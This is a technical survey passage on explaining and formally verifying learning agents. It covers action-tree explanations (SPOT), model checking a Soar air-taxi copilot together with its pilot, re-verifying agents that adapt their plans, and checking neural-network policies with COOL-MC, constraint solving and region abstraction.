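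Exact search works only when the region is small enough to explore. For images, other researchers train a network to generate a similar picture in which the agent would act differently. Saulières shows one such picture from the game Ms. Pac-Man in which the character is missing from the maze, so it can hardly explain why the agent would move her left.

### What happens next

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) explains an action by simulating what could follow it. The method, SPOT, starts from the current state and samples actions from the agent's policy, 100 in the paper's test. It groups identical actions, simulates each distinct one once, and labels the branch with the number of times that action came up. It repeats this from each new state, down to a fixed depth. The result is a tree of possible futures in which the branches with the highest counts are those the agent favours.

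Gozlan and Goldman prove that if one action is more probable than any other, the chance that it also gets the highest count approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. The closer the probabilities are, the more samples are needed. With two actions at 60% and 40%, 100 samples correctly identify the more probable one about 98% of the time. At 51% and 49%, that falls to about 58%.

The second theorem shows that as a policy approaches an even split between k actions, the chance that the highest count goes to the wrong action approaches (k − 1)/k. For a traffic light with four settings, this limit is 75%, no better than picking a setting at random. An operator would need to see the counts themselves, since a split of 26, 25, 25 and 24 is a warning that the top branch means very little.

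Both theorems concern action probabilities, which most policy networks output, so an engineer could read them directly and avoid the sampling error. Sampling keeps the tree small by leaving out unlikely actions, although an action with a probability of 1% still has a 63% chance of appearing among 100 samples. For agents that have only Q-values, SPOT converts these to probabilities using the Boltzmann rule at a temperature of 1. In the four-state model, Q-values of 0.86 and 0.32 become 63% and 37%, which makes the agent look undecided although it always picks a0.

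The tree also branches only on the agent's choices, not on chance. From state 0 of that model, a0 leads straight to the goal 30% of the time. If this happens in the one simulation that SPOT runs, the operator sees a safe future that doesn't include the empty state.

Gozlan and Goldman tested SPOT on a simulated crossroads, where the agent recommends one of four signal settings every five seconds and a human operator can overrule it. Ten minutes into the run, they stopped a vehicle in a northbound lane for ten minutes, beyond the range of the sensors, and the agent could not observe the queue that built up. SPOT compares the most likely future with the one that begins with the second most frequent action. It then scores trends in reward, queues and estimated value, and recommends that the operator trust the agent, watch it or intervene.

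Ten seconds after the blockage began, SPOT advised the operator to intervene and switch to another setting, although the agent strongly favoured its own choice and the sensor readings looked normal. SHAP, which uses only the current readings, did not indicate a problem. Later in the blockage, SPOT advised trusting the agent.

The demonstration is attractive, but SPOT's simulator presumably continued from a state that included the stalled vehicle. At a real crossroads, someone would have to set up the simulator from the sensor readings, which would show a clear road. The tree also covers only the next three decisions, or 15 seconds. Beyond that, it relies on the agent's own value estimates, which come from the same limited sensors. Gozlan and Goldman present two decisions in detail, but they do not report whether following the advice shortened the queues, and they leave tests with users for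 later.

An operator may also want to compare the agent's choice with an alternative that the agent would never consider. Kim and colleagues let the operator describe such an alternative in ordinary language. They studied an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. A language model selects the explanation tool for each question, and it chose the right one for 96.7% of questions. If the operator asks for a different kind of controller, such as one that only switches the pumps on and off, the model writes code for it, a second model checks the code, and a simulation shows the outcome.

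For requests such as "more conservative", the system scales how far each action moves from the previous one. If the agent raises a pump from 4 to 8 volts, a factor of 0.5 ("conservative") gives 6 volts and a factor of 1.5 ("aggressive") gives 10. An operator who says "conservative" may instead mean keeping the tanks further from overflowing, which a slower pump does not guarantee.

### Computation and behaviour

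These methods differ in the access they need and in whether they reveal anything about how the agent arrives at its decision:

| Method | Access needed | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency by blurring or masking | The network's outputs for altered images | How outputs respond to inputs |
| Saliency by gradients | The network's weights | How outputs respond to tiny changes in inputs |
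| Reward decomposition | Separate rewards, usually during training | The values that the agent compares |
| *STACHE* | Answers from the policy; discrete variables | Which inputs lead to which action |
| SPOT | Action probabilities; a simulator | Likely actions and their simulated results |

Reward decomposition has helped people understand agents in tests. It is also the only one of these methods that reports numbers the agent uses to choose an action, provided the agent chooses by comparing Q-values. In an actor-critic agent, the critic estimates values but does not pick the action. Even when the agent does compare Q-values, the method does not explain how the network arrived at −8 for the risk of a crash.

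The other methods describe the agent's behaviour. This includes gradient saliency, which uses the weights only to calculate how the output would change if the input changed. This isn't a drawback for an operator who wants to predict what the agent will do, but an engineer who has to repair the agent also needs to know why it made its choice.

### From one decision to the whole policy

A local explanation can be correct and still give the wrong idea of the policy. Suppose a delivery robot can carry up to five boxes. If a person is in front of it, it stops when carrying three boxes or fewer but drives on when carrying four or five. One day it stops for a person while carrying one box, and the operator asks what would have changed the decision.

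The smallest change that would make the robot drive on is removing the person. Adding or removing one box would not change its decision, but adding three would. The shorter version of the search would stop before trying three extra boxes and report only the person. The gradient with respect to the number of boxes would also be zero. The operator reads, correctly, that the robot stopped because of the person and would otherwise have continued, but wrongly concludes that it stops for people.

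More explanations of the same kind would not help if the robot seldom carries a heavy load. The full robustness region would help, because it covers only zero to three boxes, but the operator would have to notice that it leaves out heavier loads. Verifying the general claim requires checking every state with a person in front of the robot. A model checker can do that kind of check, and can also replace an action throughout a policy and verify the result again.

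## Model checking rule-based agents that learn

To check a rule-based agent in every situation, an engineer must first turn its rules into a model that a checker can explore. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, did this for a Soar agent that acts as copilot in an air taxi, where the pilot always makes the final decision. This agent is the forerunner of the pilot-warning agent, but it does not learn. It prepares the aircraft for take-off and landing, warns the pilot when a position sensor becomes unreliable, and proposes other landing sites if the pilot calls off a landing.

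### From a Soar rule to a model

One of the agent's rules proposes the action "takeoff" if the current task is take-off, the aircraft is in vertical flight mode and the throttle is below 0.9. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote a program that translates such rules for nuXmv, a model checker that can handle real numbers as well as whole numbers and names. With shortened variable names, the result looks like this:

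```
next(action) = case
    phase = run & task = takeoff & mode = vertical & throttle < 0.9 : takeoff;
    TRUE : action;
```

If all the conditions before the colon are true, the next action is "takeoff". Otherwise the action stays as it was.

The translator builds the whole model in five steps:

1. Find every variable in the rules and write out Soar's abbreviations in full.
2. Give each variable a type. Soar does not declare types, so the translator infers them from the values in the rules. If the values are names, such as "vertical" and "horizontal", it lists them all.
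3. Create two phases, "start" and "run", to imitate Soar's cycle of selecting an action and applying it.
4. Turn the conditions of each rule into a guard, a test that must be true before the model can make a particular change.
5. Turn the rule's effects into assignments that set the next value of each variable.

nuXmv then looks for a run of the model that violates a given property. The model has no probabilities, so a property either holds on every run or fails with a counterexample.

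The order of the lines matters, because nuXmv uses the first one whose guard is true. The translator puts actions with a priority at the top and all others below them, with no finer ranking. Soar's learned preferences are numbers that can change with every reward, so this model cannot represent them. Even without learning, if two actions without priority are possible, the model always takes the one listed first, whereas Soar may open a subproblem to decide between them. A proof about the model could therefore miss something the agent does.

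The method is good at finding gaps between rules. The agent had rules for throttle values below 0.9 and above 0.9, but none for exactly 0.9, so the throttle could rise past its maximum of 1.0. This is probably because the last line of the translated rule keeps the previous action going if no guard is true. A simulation in which the throttle jumps from 0.89 to 0.91 would not reveal the gap.

### The pilot as a component

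Flight safety also depends on what the pilot does, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues included the pilot in a second model. It describes the pilot, the agent and the sensors as separate components, each with a contract that states what the component may assume and what it guarantees. A tool called AGREE can prove properties of the whole team from these contracts, without examining how each component works internally.

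The pilot's contract is to answer "agree" or "disagree" one step after the agent reports that a sensor is unreliable, and at no other time. The agent's contract is to keep using the current sensor unless a reliable replacement is available and the pilot agrees that the current sensor is unreliable.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that no one can impose a contract on a person. They treat the contract as a description of expected behaviour, which engineers can test with pilots in a simulator. A display can also enforce parts of it, for example by greying out the "abort landing" button when the aircraft is not landing.

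The team formulated nine properties and proved them with AGREE. One is that the active sensor does not change if the pilot disagrees with a warning. Three others rule out GPS, lidar or the inertial sensor being the only reliable one. These three follow from the definition of "reliable", which requires a sensor's position to be close to that of at least one other sensor, so there is never exactly one reliable sensor. If two sensors shared an error, the definition would count both as reliable and the third, correct sensor as unreliable, and all nine proofs would still hold.

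The most useful property concerns when the aircraft may rely on a bad sensor. If the active sensor is unreliable, at least one of these must be true:

- The pilot disagreed with the agent's warning.
- The sensor has only just become unreliable.
- No reliable sensor was available one step earlier.

These proofs show that the team has the nine properties if the pilot and the agent both keep their contracts. The researchers used the translated rules to check whether the agent keeps its contract.

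### Fifty queries and nine errors

Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran 24 queries on the scenario with an unreliable sensor and 26 on the aborted landing. They give examples of several kinds:

| Kind of query | Example |
|---|---|
| Reachability | The altitude eventually exceeds 10,000 |
| Invariant | The throttle never exceeds 1.0 |
| Response to an event | Whenever the GPS error is over the limit, the agent eventually marks the sensor as unreliable |
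| Unusual situation | The agent is using the lidar by the time a counter passes 5 |

The pattern the paper prints for unusual situations is too weak for its purpose. It has the form F(X p → q), where X means "at the next step" and F means "at some point", so the implication needs to be true only once. Let p be "the counter is at most 5" and q be "the agent is using the lidar". If the agent never switched and the counter reached 6, p would be false at that point, which would make the implication true and let the query pass. A query that required the agent to be using the lidar whenever the counter equals 5 would not have this gap. The queries the team ran may have been stricter than the printed pattern.

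Together, formal analysis and simulation uncovered nine errors:

| Location | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's design | 5 | Missed the pilot's "agree" or "disagree"; missed the pilot's choice of a new landing site; did not reset the abort command afterwards; had no rule for a throttle of 0.9; did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable |
| Translation | 2 | Included an internal Soar variable that the model did not need; declared some real numbers as integers |
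| Agent's requirements | 1 | Misplaced parentheses in the formula for recommending a sensor |
| Pilot's requirements | 1 | Expected the choice of landing site one step too late |

Three of the five design errors concern the pilot's replies and commands, which supports the decision to model the pilot. The two translation errors show that the translator can also contain bugs.

The missing check on the replacement sensor has a limited effect under the contract's definition of "reliable". If the active sensor is unreliable, the other two are either both reliable or both unreliable, so the check matters when all three disagree or when a sensor's status changes before the switch. In the first case, the contract requires keeping the current sensor, but the agent could ask the pilot to swap one unreliable sensor for another.

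This error also breaks the link between the two sets of proofs, because the properties of the team depend on a contract that the agent does not satisfy. The mismatch arose partly because the researchers designed the agent and the architecture model in parallel. The contract refers to a "recommended sensor", which the agent does not have. The researchers therefore checked the closest equivalent they could express in nuXmv, which is that the agent does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees, and the agent passed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that in future the agent's interface should come directly from the architecture model.

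### Proofs that succeed too easily

At one point the model declared the air brake variable with the wrong type, and the checker passed every property that should have failed, probably because the wrong type left the model with no possible runs. For example, if a variable must be a whole number and a rule sets it to 0.5, the model cannot take that step. If there are no runs, the checker finds no violations, so even a false property passes.

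The team noticed the problem because some properties passed immediately. Engineers can test for it by asking the checker to prove something they know is false, such as "the throttle is always zero", and making sure it returns a counterexample. The query about reaching an altitude of 10,000 would not reveal it, because that query requires every run to reach that altitude and so also passes if there are no runs.

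A model can also allow too many runs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues took the aircraft's dynamics from the flight simulator X-Plane and gave the checker a template of them, including how altitude depends on throttle. Without this template, one counterexample had the aircraft at full throttle with its altitude still at zero. In another, the sensors went wrong but recovered before the agent had diagnosed the problem.

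The aircraft that stays on the ground at full throttle is clearly unrealistic, at least if its engines work. The brief sensor error is realistic, since a GPS receiver could easily lose accuracy for a moment as the aircraft passes a tall building. If the template excludes such errors, the proofs do not cover what the agent does when they occur. Any assumption that engineers add to remove false alarms can also remove real ones.

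The proofs also leave out the software around the rules. The translator does not cover the Java program that calculates the differences between sensors, plans routes over less populated areas and finds nearby airports. The agent's commands took time to reach this program and have an effect, so the agent sometimes repeated them. The team solved this by storing a copy of each command until it took effect.

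### When the pilot does not respond

The 2021 study assumed that the pilot always answers. In their 2025 extension, Ganeriwala and colleagues dropped this assumption. They used AMASE, which extends AGREE to faulty components, to add a "fault" that makes the pilot stay silent after a warning.

Two requirements then failed. One was that the pilot responds, which a silent pilot violates by definition. The other was the requirement on when an unreliable sensor may remain active. The counterexample takes only two steps:

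| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Active sensor | Sensor 1 | Sensor 1 |
| Size of its error | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Agent's assessment | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Previously recommended sensor | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
| Pilot's response | None | None |

At step 1, the pilot has not disagreed, sensor 1 was already unreliable and another sensor was available, so none of the three permitted reasons applies. Yet the agent has done nothing wrong if it may switch only when the pilot agrees, as in the 2021 contract. The flaw is in how the design divides responsibility between pilot and agent, and the team could not have found it by checking the agent against its own contract.

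The agent's automatic switch after five seconds may not close this gap, because it presumably applies only in the safety range and the errors in the counterexample are smaller. The designers would have to let the agent switch at lower error levels too, or accept that a distracted pilot may fly for a while on a sensor that the agent has identified as unreliable.

### Proving what the agent believes

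The aircraft template and the silent pilot both raise the question of how much of the world a proof should cover. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) argues for leaving most of it out and proving, above all, that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

Their method is meant for agents that store explicit beliefs and goals and choose plans on that basis. The usual safety property is □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

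□ B ¬bad

where B stands for "the agent believes that". Similarly, "something good eventually happens" becomes "the agent eventually believes that something good has happened".

They paraphrase the formula as saying that the agent never believes something bad happens, but this is a weaker condition. An agent with no information about its position does not believe it is about to hit a building, so it satisfies the paraphrase but not the formula, which requires the agent to believe that it is safe. The formula is the better requirement for a vehicle carrying passengers.

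To check such a property, engineers use the agent's program to work out what information the agent could receive, and the model checker then tries every combination. For the air taxi, these would include a pilot who never answers and a sensor that recovers too soon, even if no one had thought of these cases in advance. They would also include impossible cases, such as full throttle with no gain in altitude. Engineers can exclude these by adding an assumption to the property, as in "if the aircraft climbs at full throttle, then the agent never chooses...". Anyone who relies on the proof can see this assumption, whereas one built into a template is easy to overlook. However, the number of combinations can become very large.

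Dennis and colleagues also prefer, where possible, to check the agent's actual program instead of a translation. Tools such as Java Pathfinder do this by going through every way the program can run. This avoids translation errors but is usually much slower.

A correct proof about the agent's decisions does not rule out a crash, because the agent's beliefs can be false. If the lidar and the inertial sensor share an error, for example, the agent may believe that its path is clear and fly into a building. Dennis and colleagues say that their guarantees cover the agent's decisions and not the effects of those decisions. They leave sensors and controls to a separate analysis, and logical reasoning can then combine the results. This makes sense if the agent replaces a human pilot in an otherwise trusted aircraft and the question is whether it decides as a pilot would with the same information.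 It is less reassuring where the sensors are the main source of danger, as they are for a taxi flying between tall buildings.

Learning adds another difficulty because an agent that has learned only how much reward to expect from each action has no belief about safety for an engineer to check. The method could apply to a Soar agent's explicit facts and rules, but not directly to the reward estimates it has learned.

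### Leaving the learned choices open

Bhattacharyya and colleagues left learning to future work. Ganeriwala and colleagues describe their group's framework up to 2023 as having no preference learning. They added it to the agent, but only partly to the architecture model. The model includes the messages the agent learns from, which are its alerts and the pilot's responses, but not how those responses change the agent's scores.

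The model requires the agent to judge a sensor reliable if its error is in the normal range and unreliable if its error is in the safety range. This suggests that either judgement is allowed at levels 1 and 2, where the agent learns. If so, the proofs hold for all 64 alerting policies that the agent could learn, including the opposite of what the pilot wants. The proofs may also guarantee less than they seem to, because an agent that has learned to treat level 2 errors as acceptable could keep using the sensor without ever asking the pilot, and the requirement on unreliable sensors would not apply.

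Ganeriwala and colleagues report tests of the learned alerting but no proof. They also mention 2021 work by Neogi and colleagues on chunking, the mechanism by which Soar writes new rules, in agents that handle emergencies on unmanned aircraft. According to Ganeriwala and colleagues, that work did not evaluate human-machine interaction or cover failures of several sensors.

Leaving learned choices open works well if learning affects only which permitted action the agent picks. Reward learning in Soar qualifies because it changes the scores of proposed actions but not the conditions for proposing them. If a model lets the agent take any proposed action at any time, a proof about the model covers every score the agent could learn, so it still holds after training. The translator's fixed order of priorities does not allow this, so an engineer would have to change it.

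The drawback is that the property must hold even if the agent learns badly. In the four-state model, the highest failure probability over all policies is 0.68, but the agent that learned to pick a0 fails with probability 0.14. An engineer who needs the lower figure has to check the learned policy, and check again if it changes. Chunking is harder to allow for, because a new rule can change what the agent does in a given situation. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) cites members of the Soar project as saying that chunking can make a system substantially less predictable.

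### Which changes preserve which properties

Gordon examines when an agent that changes its own plan has to verify the plan again. Engineers verify the plan before deploying the agent, which then adapts it in small steps. If a step might have broken a verified property, a model checker tests the new plan. If the test fails, the agent tries a different change or repairs the plan.

A plan in this sense is a finite-state automaton, with states and transitions between them. Each transition has a condition that specifies which actions cause it. The plan determines which actions the agent may take in each state but not which one it picks, so the proofs hold whichever it picks.

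Gordon's example is a planetary mission in which one rover collects samples and passes them to a second rover, which takes them to a lander. The mission has two requirements:

- The second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth. This is a "never" property.
- Whenever the first rover delivers, the lander eventually receives something. This is a "response" property, in which one event (the trigger) requires another to follow.

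Suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan. Gordon proves that this change needs no new check. Deleting an action can only reduce the action sequences the plan allows, so if every sequence satisfied a property before, the remaining ones still do. This is true even if the deletion cuts the path from a trigger to its response, because the sequences that used this path disappear too. Narrowing a transition's condition is safe for the same reason.

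An agent that deletes too much may have no sequences left. Its plan is then useless, even though it satisfies every property, as the model with the mistyped air brake probably did. Gordon notes that the agent has to check for this separately and leaves the method to later work.

Adding a transition, or widening the condition on one, is not guaranteed to preserve a property, since the new action may be one the property forbids. Redirecting an action, so that it leads the agent to a different state, is an intermediate case. If the plan already had a transition to that state, or if the agent stays where it is, no new state or action becomes reachable, so "never" properties still hold.

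Response properties may stop holding when the agent changes its plan, because redirecting an action can create a loop. Suppose a plan guarantees that action d eventually follows every action a. The agent then changes the plan so that a, which used to lead towards d, leaves the agent in the same state. The agent can now repeat a forever without reaching d.

| Change to a single plan | "Never" properties | "Response" properties |
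|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition or narrow its condition | Preserved | Preserved |
| Redirect an action along an existing transition or back to the same state | Preserved | Need a new check |
| Add a transition or widen its condition | Need a new check | Need a new check |

If several agents each change their own plan, only deleting and narrowing keep their guarantees. Redirecting is no longer safe, even for "never" properties. For example, the lander might stay in its transmitting state where it would previously have moved on to receiving. The lander's own plan has no new states, but the team can now reach a state in which both rovers are delivering while the lander is still transmitting.

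### Rechecking only what changed

When a new check is necessary, it can reuse results from the previous one. A joint state lists the current state of every agent. If the lander changes the result of one action in one state, only the joint states that include this lander state need updating, and only for that action. The search can start from the affected joint states that the previous check reached, because nothing before them has changed. For a "never" property, it can also skip most of the states that the previous check covered.

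If the agent widens a condition in a single plan, verification needs almost no search. For a "never" property, the checker only has to test whether any newly allowed action is forbidden. For a response property, the new actions must not be triggers, and if all the old actions on that transition counted as responses, the new ones must too.

Gordon measured the savings on randomly generated plans for three agents. In the larger test, each agent had 45 states, which makes 91,125 joint states, and there were 12 joint actions. The times are averages over 30 runs and include updating the joint plan where necessary:

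| Change | Property | Full check | Limited check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single change, separate plans | Never | 0.405 s | 0.001 s |
| Any single change, separate plans | Response | 0.771 s | 0.093 s |
| Wider condition, one joint plan | Never | 0.205 s | 0.000002 s |
| Wider condition, one joint plan | Response | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s |

Gordon's most striking claim, a speedup of half a billion times, comes from the last row, but the two checks do different amounts of work. The full check took 48 minutes because it listed every violation, more than 12,000 per run on average, and each one started a further search. The limited check only reports whether to avoid the change. A full check that stopped at the first violation would probably be much faster. For separate plans, where no violations occurred, the limited check of response properties was about eight times as fast as the full check.

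The fastest check for response properties never passes a harmful change, but it flags many harmless ones. In the larger test, it flagged changes in 73% of runs, and half of all its verdicts were false alarms, so roughly two out of three flags were unfounded. Gordon replies that the check is so fast that an agent could try many other changes in the time a full check takes. The agent could also run a slower check whenever the fast one flags a change. Without that second check, the agent could never add a new trigger this way, even if the required response always followed.

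Gordon's method handles one change at a time and does not cover probabilities or deadlines. It also requires a plan with separate transitions, so that an engineer can identify which ones have changed. A Soar agent could meet this requirement if its translator produced a new model after each chunk. The search could then start from the states in which the new rule applies. A neural network has no separate transitions to compare, since a single training step adjusts weights that can affect the agent's choice in many states.

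## Model checking neural network policies

An engineer can translate a Soar agent one rule at a time, but a neural network has no separate rules to translate. In principle, an engineer could derive them. Most policy networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any pattern of "on" and "off" neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, so each pattern corresponds to one rule. But two layers of 32 neurons allow 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 18 billion billion. Many never occur, but finding the ones that do is a hard search problem.

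Engineers get around this by querying the network for its action in each state it reaches, calculating what it might do over a whole region of states, or running it many times and drawing statistical conclusions.

### Asking the network state by state

In 2022, Gross and three co-authors published COOL-MC, the tool behind the platelet study. It takes a trained network and a model of the environment in PRISM's language, and builds the induced Markov chain as follows:

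1. Put the initial state in a queue.
2. Take a state from the queue and ask the network for its action there.
3. Look up that action in the model and add every possible next state to the chain, with its probability.
4. Put any next state that is new in the queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

COOL-MC then passes the chain to the model checker Storm. In the four-state model, if the network picks a0 in state 0, COOL-MC reaches state 1 and the goal and never explores a1. From state 1 it reaches the empty state, after which it finds no new states, and Storm returns the failure probability of 0.14.

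The chain is exact, so Storm's answers are exact for the model. They can concern any PCTL property, including those without a time limit, and also expected times, such as the average number of steps before a collision. The network's architecture doesn't matter, because COOL-MC needs only its answers. The largest networks in the 2022 paper had four layers of 512 neurons, and the whole experiment ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

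| Task | States in the model | States in the chain | Query | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | Probability of falling into the water | 0.18 | Under 1 s |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | Probability of running out of fuel | 0 | 5 s |
| James Bond (simplified Atari game) | 172,032 | 159,744 | Probability that the game ends within 15 steps | 0.23 | 33 min |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | Expected steps until a collision | 471 | 56 min |
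| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | Expected steps until a collision | 546 | 70 min |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | Expected steps until a collision | Failed | – |

In frozen lake, the agent crosses slippery ice to reach a Frisbee and moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. Solving the equations for this map gives 3/17, or about 18%, as the lowest risk of falling in that any policy can achieve, so more training would not make a policy with an 18% risk any safer.

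The collision agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. On a 10 × 10 grid there are 100³ ways to place the three of them. The chain has the same number of states, so the policy can reach every arrangement. The chain is smaller than the full model mainly because it keeps one action out of four in each state, which cuts the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million. Without this reduction, Storm ran out of memory. The taxi agent visits only 3% of its states, and the platelet policy that Gross checked in 2026 reaches 5,209 of 1,684,220. Engineers cannot know how large the reduction will be until they build the chain.

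Building the model takes much longer than checking it, accounting for 65 of the 70 minutes on the 11 × 11 grid. The collision figures are better evidence of COOL-MC's capacity than of the agent's skill, because the listed training settings are for a much smaller grid on which the agent never slipped.

### What the chain requires

Step 3 requires a complete list of next states with their probabilities, so someone must have written a model of the environment. A simulator that returns one random outcome at a time is not enough. The number of reachable states must also be finite, or the queue never empties.

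Actions must be discrete because a PRISM model has a separate command for each one. If a network outputs a continuous steering angle, the engineer has to round it to one of the angles listed in the model, and the proof then holds for the rounded policy.

The policy must also be fixed. The network has to produce the same output each time it receives a given state, so it cannot rely on memory of earlier states unless the model includes that memory. If training continues, the engineer has to rebuild the chain.

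*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the method to policies that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. It describes an earlier approach that always took the most probable action, which can seriously underestimate the risk. Suppose the agent in the four-state model picks a0 63% of the time and a1 37% of the time. Counting only a0 gives a failure probability of 14%, but the agent actually fails in 0.63 × 0.14 + 0.37 × 0.68, or about 34%, of runs.

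If the model is small, a checker can also analyse it without the network, as *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) does for a model of intensive care patients. This gives the minimum and maximum across all possible policies, which can be compared with the learned policy's figures.

### Encoding the network as constraints

Many agents deal with continuous quantities such as height and speed. Bacci and Parker (2020) point out in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a chain covering a few steps from one exact starting point would still be finite. But engineers usually want to cover a range of starting points, which contains infinitely many, so they need methods that handle all the states in a region at once.

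The simplest of these methods examines a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The engineer specifies a region of sensor readings around this situation, wide enough to include sensor noise, and asks whether any of them makes the network choose "forward".

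A solver can answer this exactly if the engineer writes the network as constraints. Suppose a neuron's weighted input z always lies between −4 and 6, and its output x is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Four inequalities and a switch δ, which is either 0 or 1, describe this neuron:

x ≥ 0, x ≥ z, x ≤ 6δ, x ≤ z + 4(1 − δ)

The inequalities force x to equal z when δ is 1 and to equal 0 when δ is 0. Everything else in the network is already linear. The solver looks for values that satisfy all the constraints and also produce the forbidden action. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the network is safe throughout the region. But in the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the number of switches, and each neuron has one.

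Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, apply this to several steps by linking copies of the network with copies of the environment. The environment can respond to each action in a limited number of ways, and the model assigns no probabilities to them. The properties are written in a bounded temporal logic, which can express, for example, that the agent is safe after k steps whatever the environment does.

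They also prove that no algorithm can verify every such system without a limit on the number of steps. The state can include two decimal numbers whose digits represent a computer's memory, and simple arithmetic can read and change these digits. An agent and environment of this kind can therefore carry out any computation. An algorithm that decided whether they ever reach a given state would also decide whether any program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

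Their main test is VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The pilot can respond with a range of accelerations, but the model includes at most three values each second, so the proofs do not cover the accelerations in between. The property to be verified is that the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in height after k seconds.

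In one counterexample, the other aircraft starts 129 feet below the pilot's own, which is descending at 22.5 feet per second. VerticalCAS advises a climb three times in a row, and the pilot accelerates as gently as the model allows. After three seconds, the difference in height is only 97.7 feet. This is not yet a near-collision, because the aircraft do not come close horizontally until 25 seconds after the encounter starts. The checks cover at most the first ten seconds, so none of them reaches the point where the aircraft could collide.

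Akintunde and colleagues compared putting every possible sequence of events into one large set of constraints with solving each sequence separately. For VerticalCAS, the single set was usually faster and gave most answers in under a second. But near the boundary between safe and unsafe starting points, several ten-step checks took 20 to 30 minutes, and one reached the one-hour time limit.

On a three-by-three version of frozen lake, proving that the agent avoids the holes for eight steps took 58 minutes with the single set of constraints, and the attempt at nine steps ran out of time. Solving the sequences separately took ten seconds for eight steps and under two minutes for ten steps. The state-by-state method would need at most nine queries to the network on this grid, and its result would hold for any number of steps. Constraints are therefore worth the effort mainly when the states are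 continuous or too numerous to visit.

### Grouping states into regions

A checker can calculate a region that is sure to contain every possible result instead of solving the constraints exactly. Suppose a robot is somewhere between positions 0 and 4 in a corridor with walls at −0.5 and 4.5. Its network moves it one unit to the right if it is below 2 and one unit to the left otherwise, so it always ends up between 1 and 3. If the checker allows both moves from every position, it calculates a range from −1 to 5 and falsely reports a possible collision with both walls. If it splits the region at 2, each half has only one action, so it calculates a range from 1 to 3 for both halves and reports no collision.

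The calculated region, called an over-approximation, contains every position the robot can reach and possibly some that it can't. If the region stays clear of the walls, so does the robot. The method can raise a false alarm when the region touches a wall that the robot can't reach, but it cannot miss a violation that exists in the model.

Bacci and Parker's method, MOSAIC, automates this for agents whose actuators sometimes fail:

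1. Cover the possible initial states with boxes, each of which is a range of values for every variable.
2. Calculate bounds on the network's outputs over each box. If they don't show that the network picks the same action throughout, cut the box in half and try again.
3. For each box and each way the action can go wrong, calculate a new box that contains every resulting state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of time steps.
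5. Treat the boxes as the states of an MDP and have PRISM calculate the highest probability of failure.

The choices in this MDP represent where in its box the agent might be. PRISM computes the maximum failure probability over these choices, which corresponds to the worst position each time, so the true failure probability is never higher than the result.

In the tests, a pendulum and a cart-pole each repeated an action by mistake 20% of the time. Their networks had three layers of 64 neurons. To cover seven time steps, MOSAIC needed about 50 minutes and 225,000 abstract states for the pendulum, and about 30 minutes and 75,000 states for the cart-pole.

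Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to policies that choose at random. The probability of an action then varies within a region, so the checker uses a range, for example "brakes with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9", and again assumes the worst. The resulting bounds depend heavily on how the engineer draws the regions. Rectangles treat each variable separately, while octagons can also capture how two variables vary together. To save time, the checker can merge a new region into a larger one that already contains it, which makes the result less precise:

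| Task | Regions | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | Rectangles, merged | 63% | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | Rectangles, not merged | 0.6% | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps | Octagons, merged | 0% | 33 min |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Coarse rectangles, merged | 62% | 29 min |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Finer octagons, not merged | 3.1% | 152 min |

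The analysis with octagons proves that the bouncing-ball agent never fails within 20 steps, so the 63% is a false alarm. A reader who saw only that figure would reject a policy that is safe over those steps. For the cruise control, nobody knows how much of the remaining 3.1% reflects real failures.

The cruise-control result also covers very little driving time. The starting states include a car that is 3 metres behind another and closing at 4 metres per second. It can slow down by only 1 metre per second each second, so it will hit the car ahead after about 0.84 seconds whatever the agent does. So if the 3.1% bound holds for every starting state, the seven steps must take less time than that.

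*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) applies a similar idea to a neural network that gives advice for avoiding aircraft collisions. It divides the possible encounters into cells and uses a network verifier to find every piece of advice the network might give in each cell. It then calculates the highest probability of reaching an unsafe cell.

### Grouping by true-or-false statements

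An engineer can also define regions by statements, called predicates, such as "the battery is below 20%" and "the truck is loaded". States that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) use this method to check network policies on planning problems. Their checker links two abstract states only if the network would choose an action that leads from some state in the first to some state in the second. If the agent cannot reach an unsafe abstract state through these links, the policy is safe.

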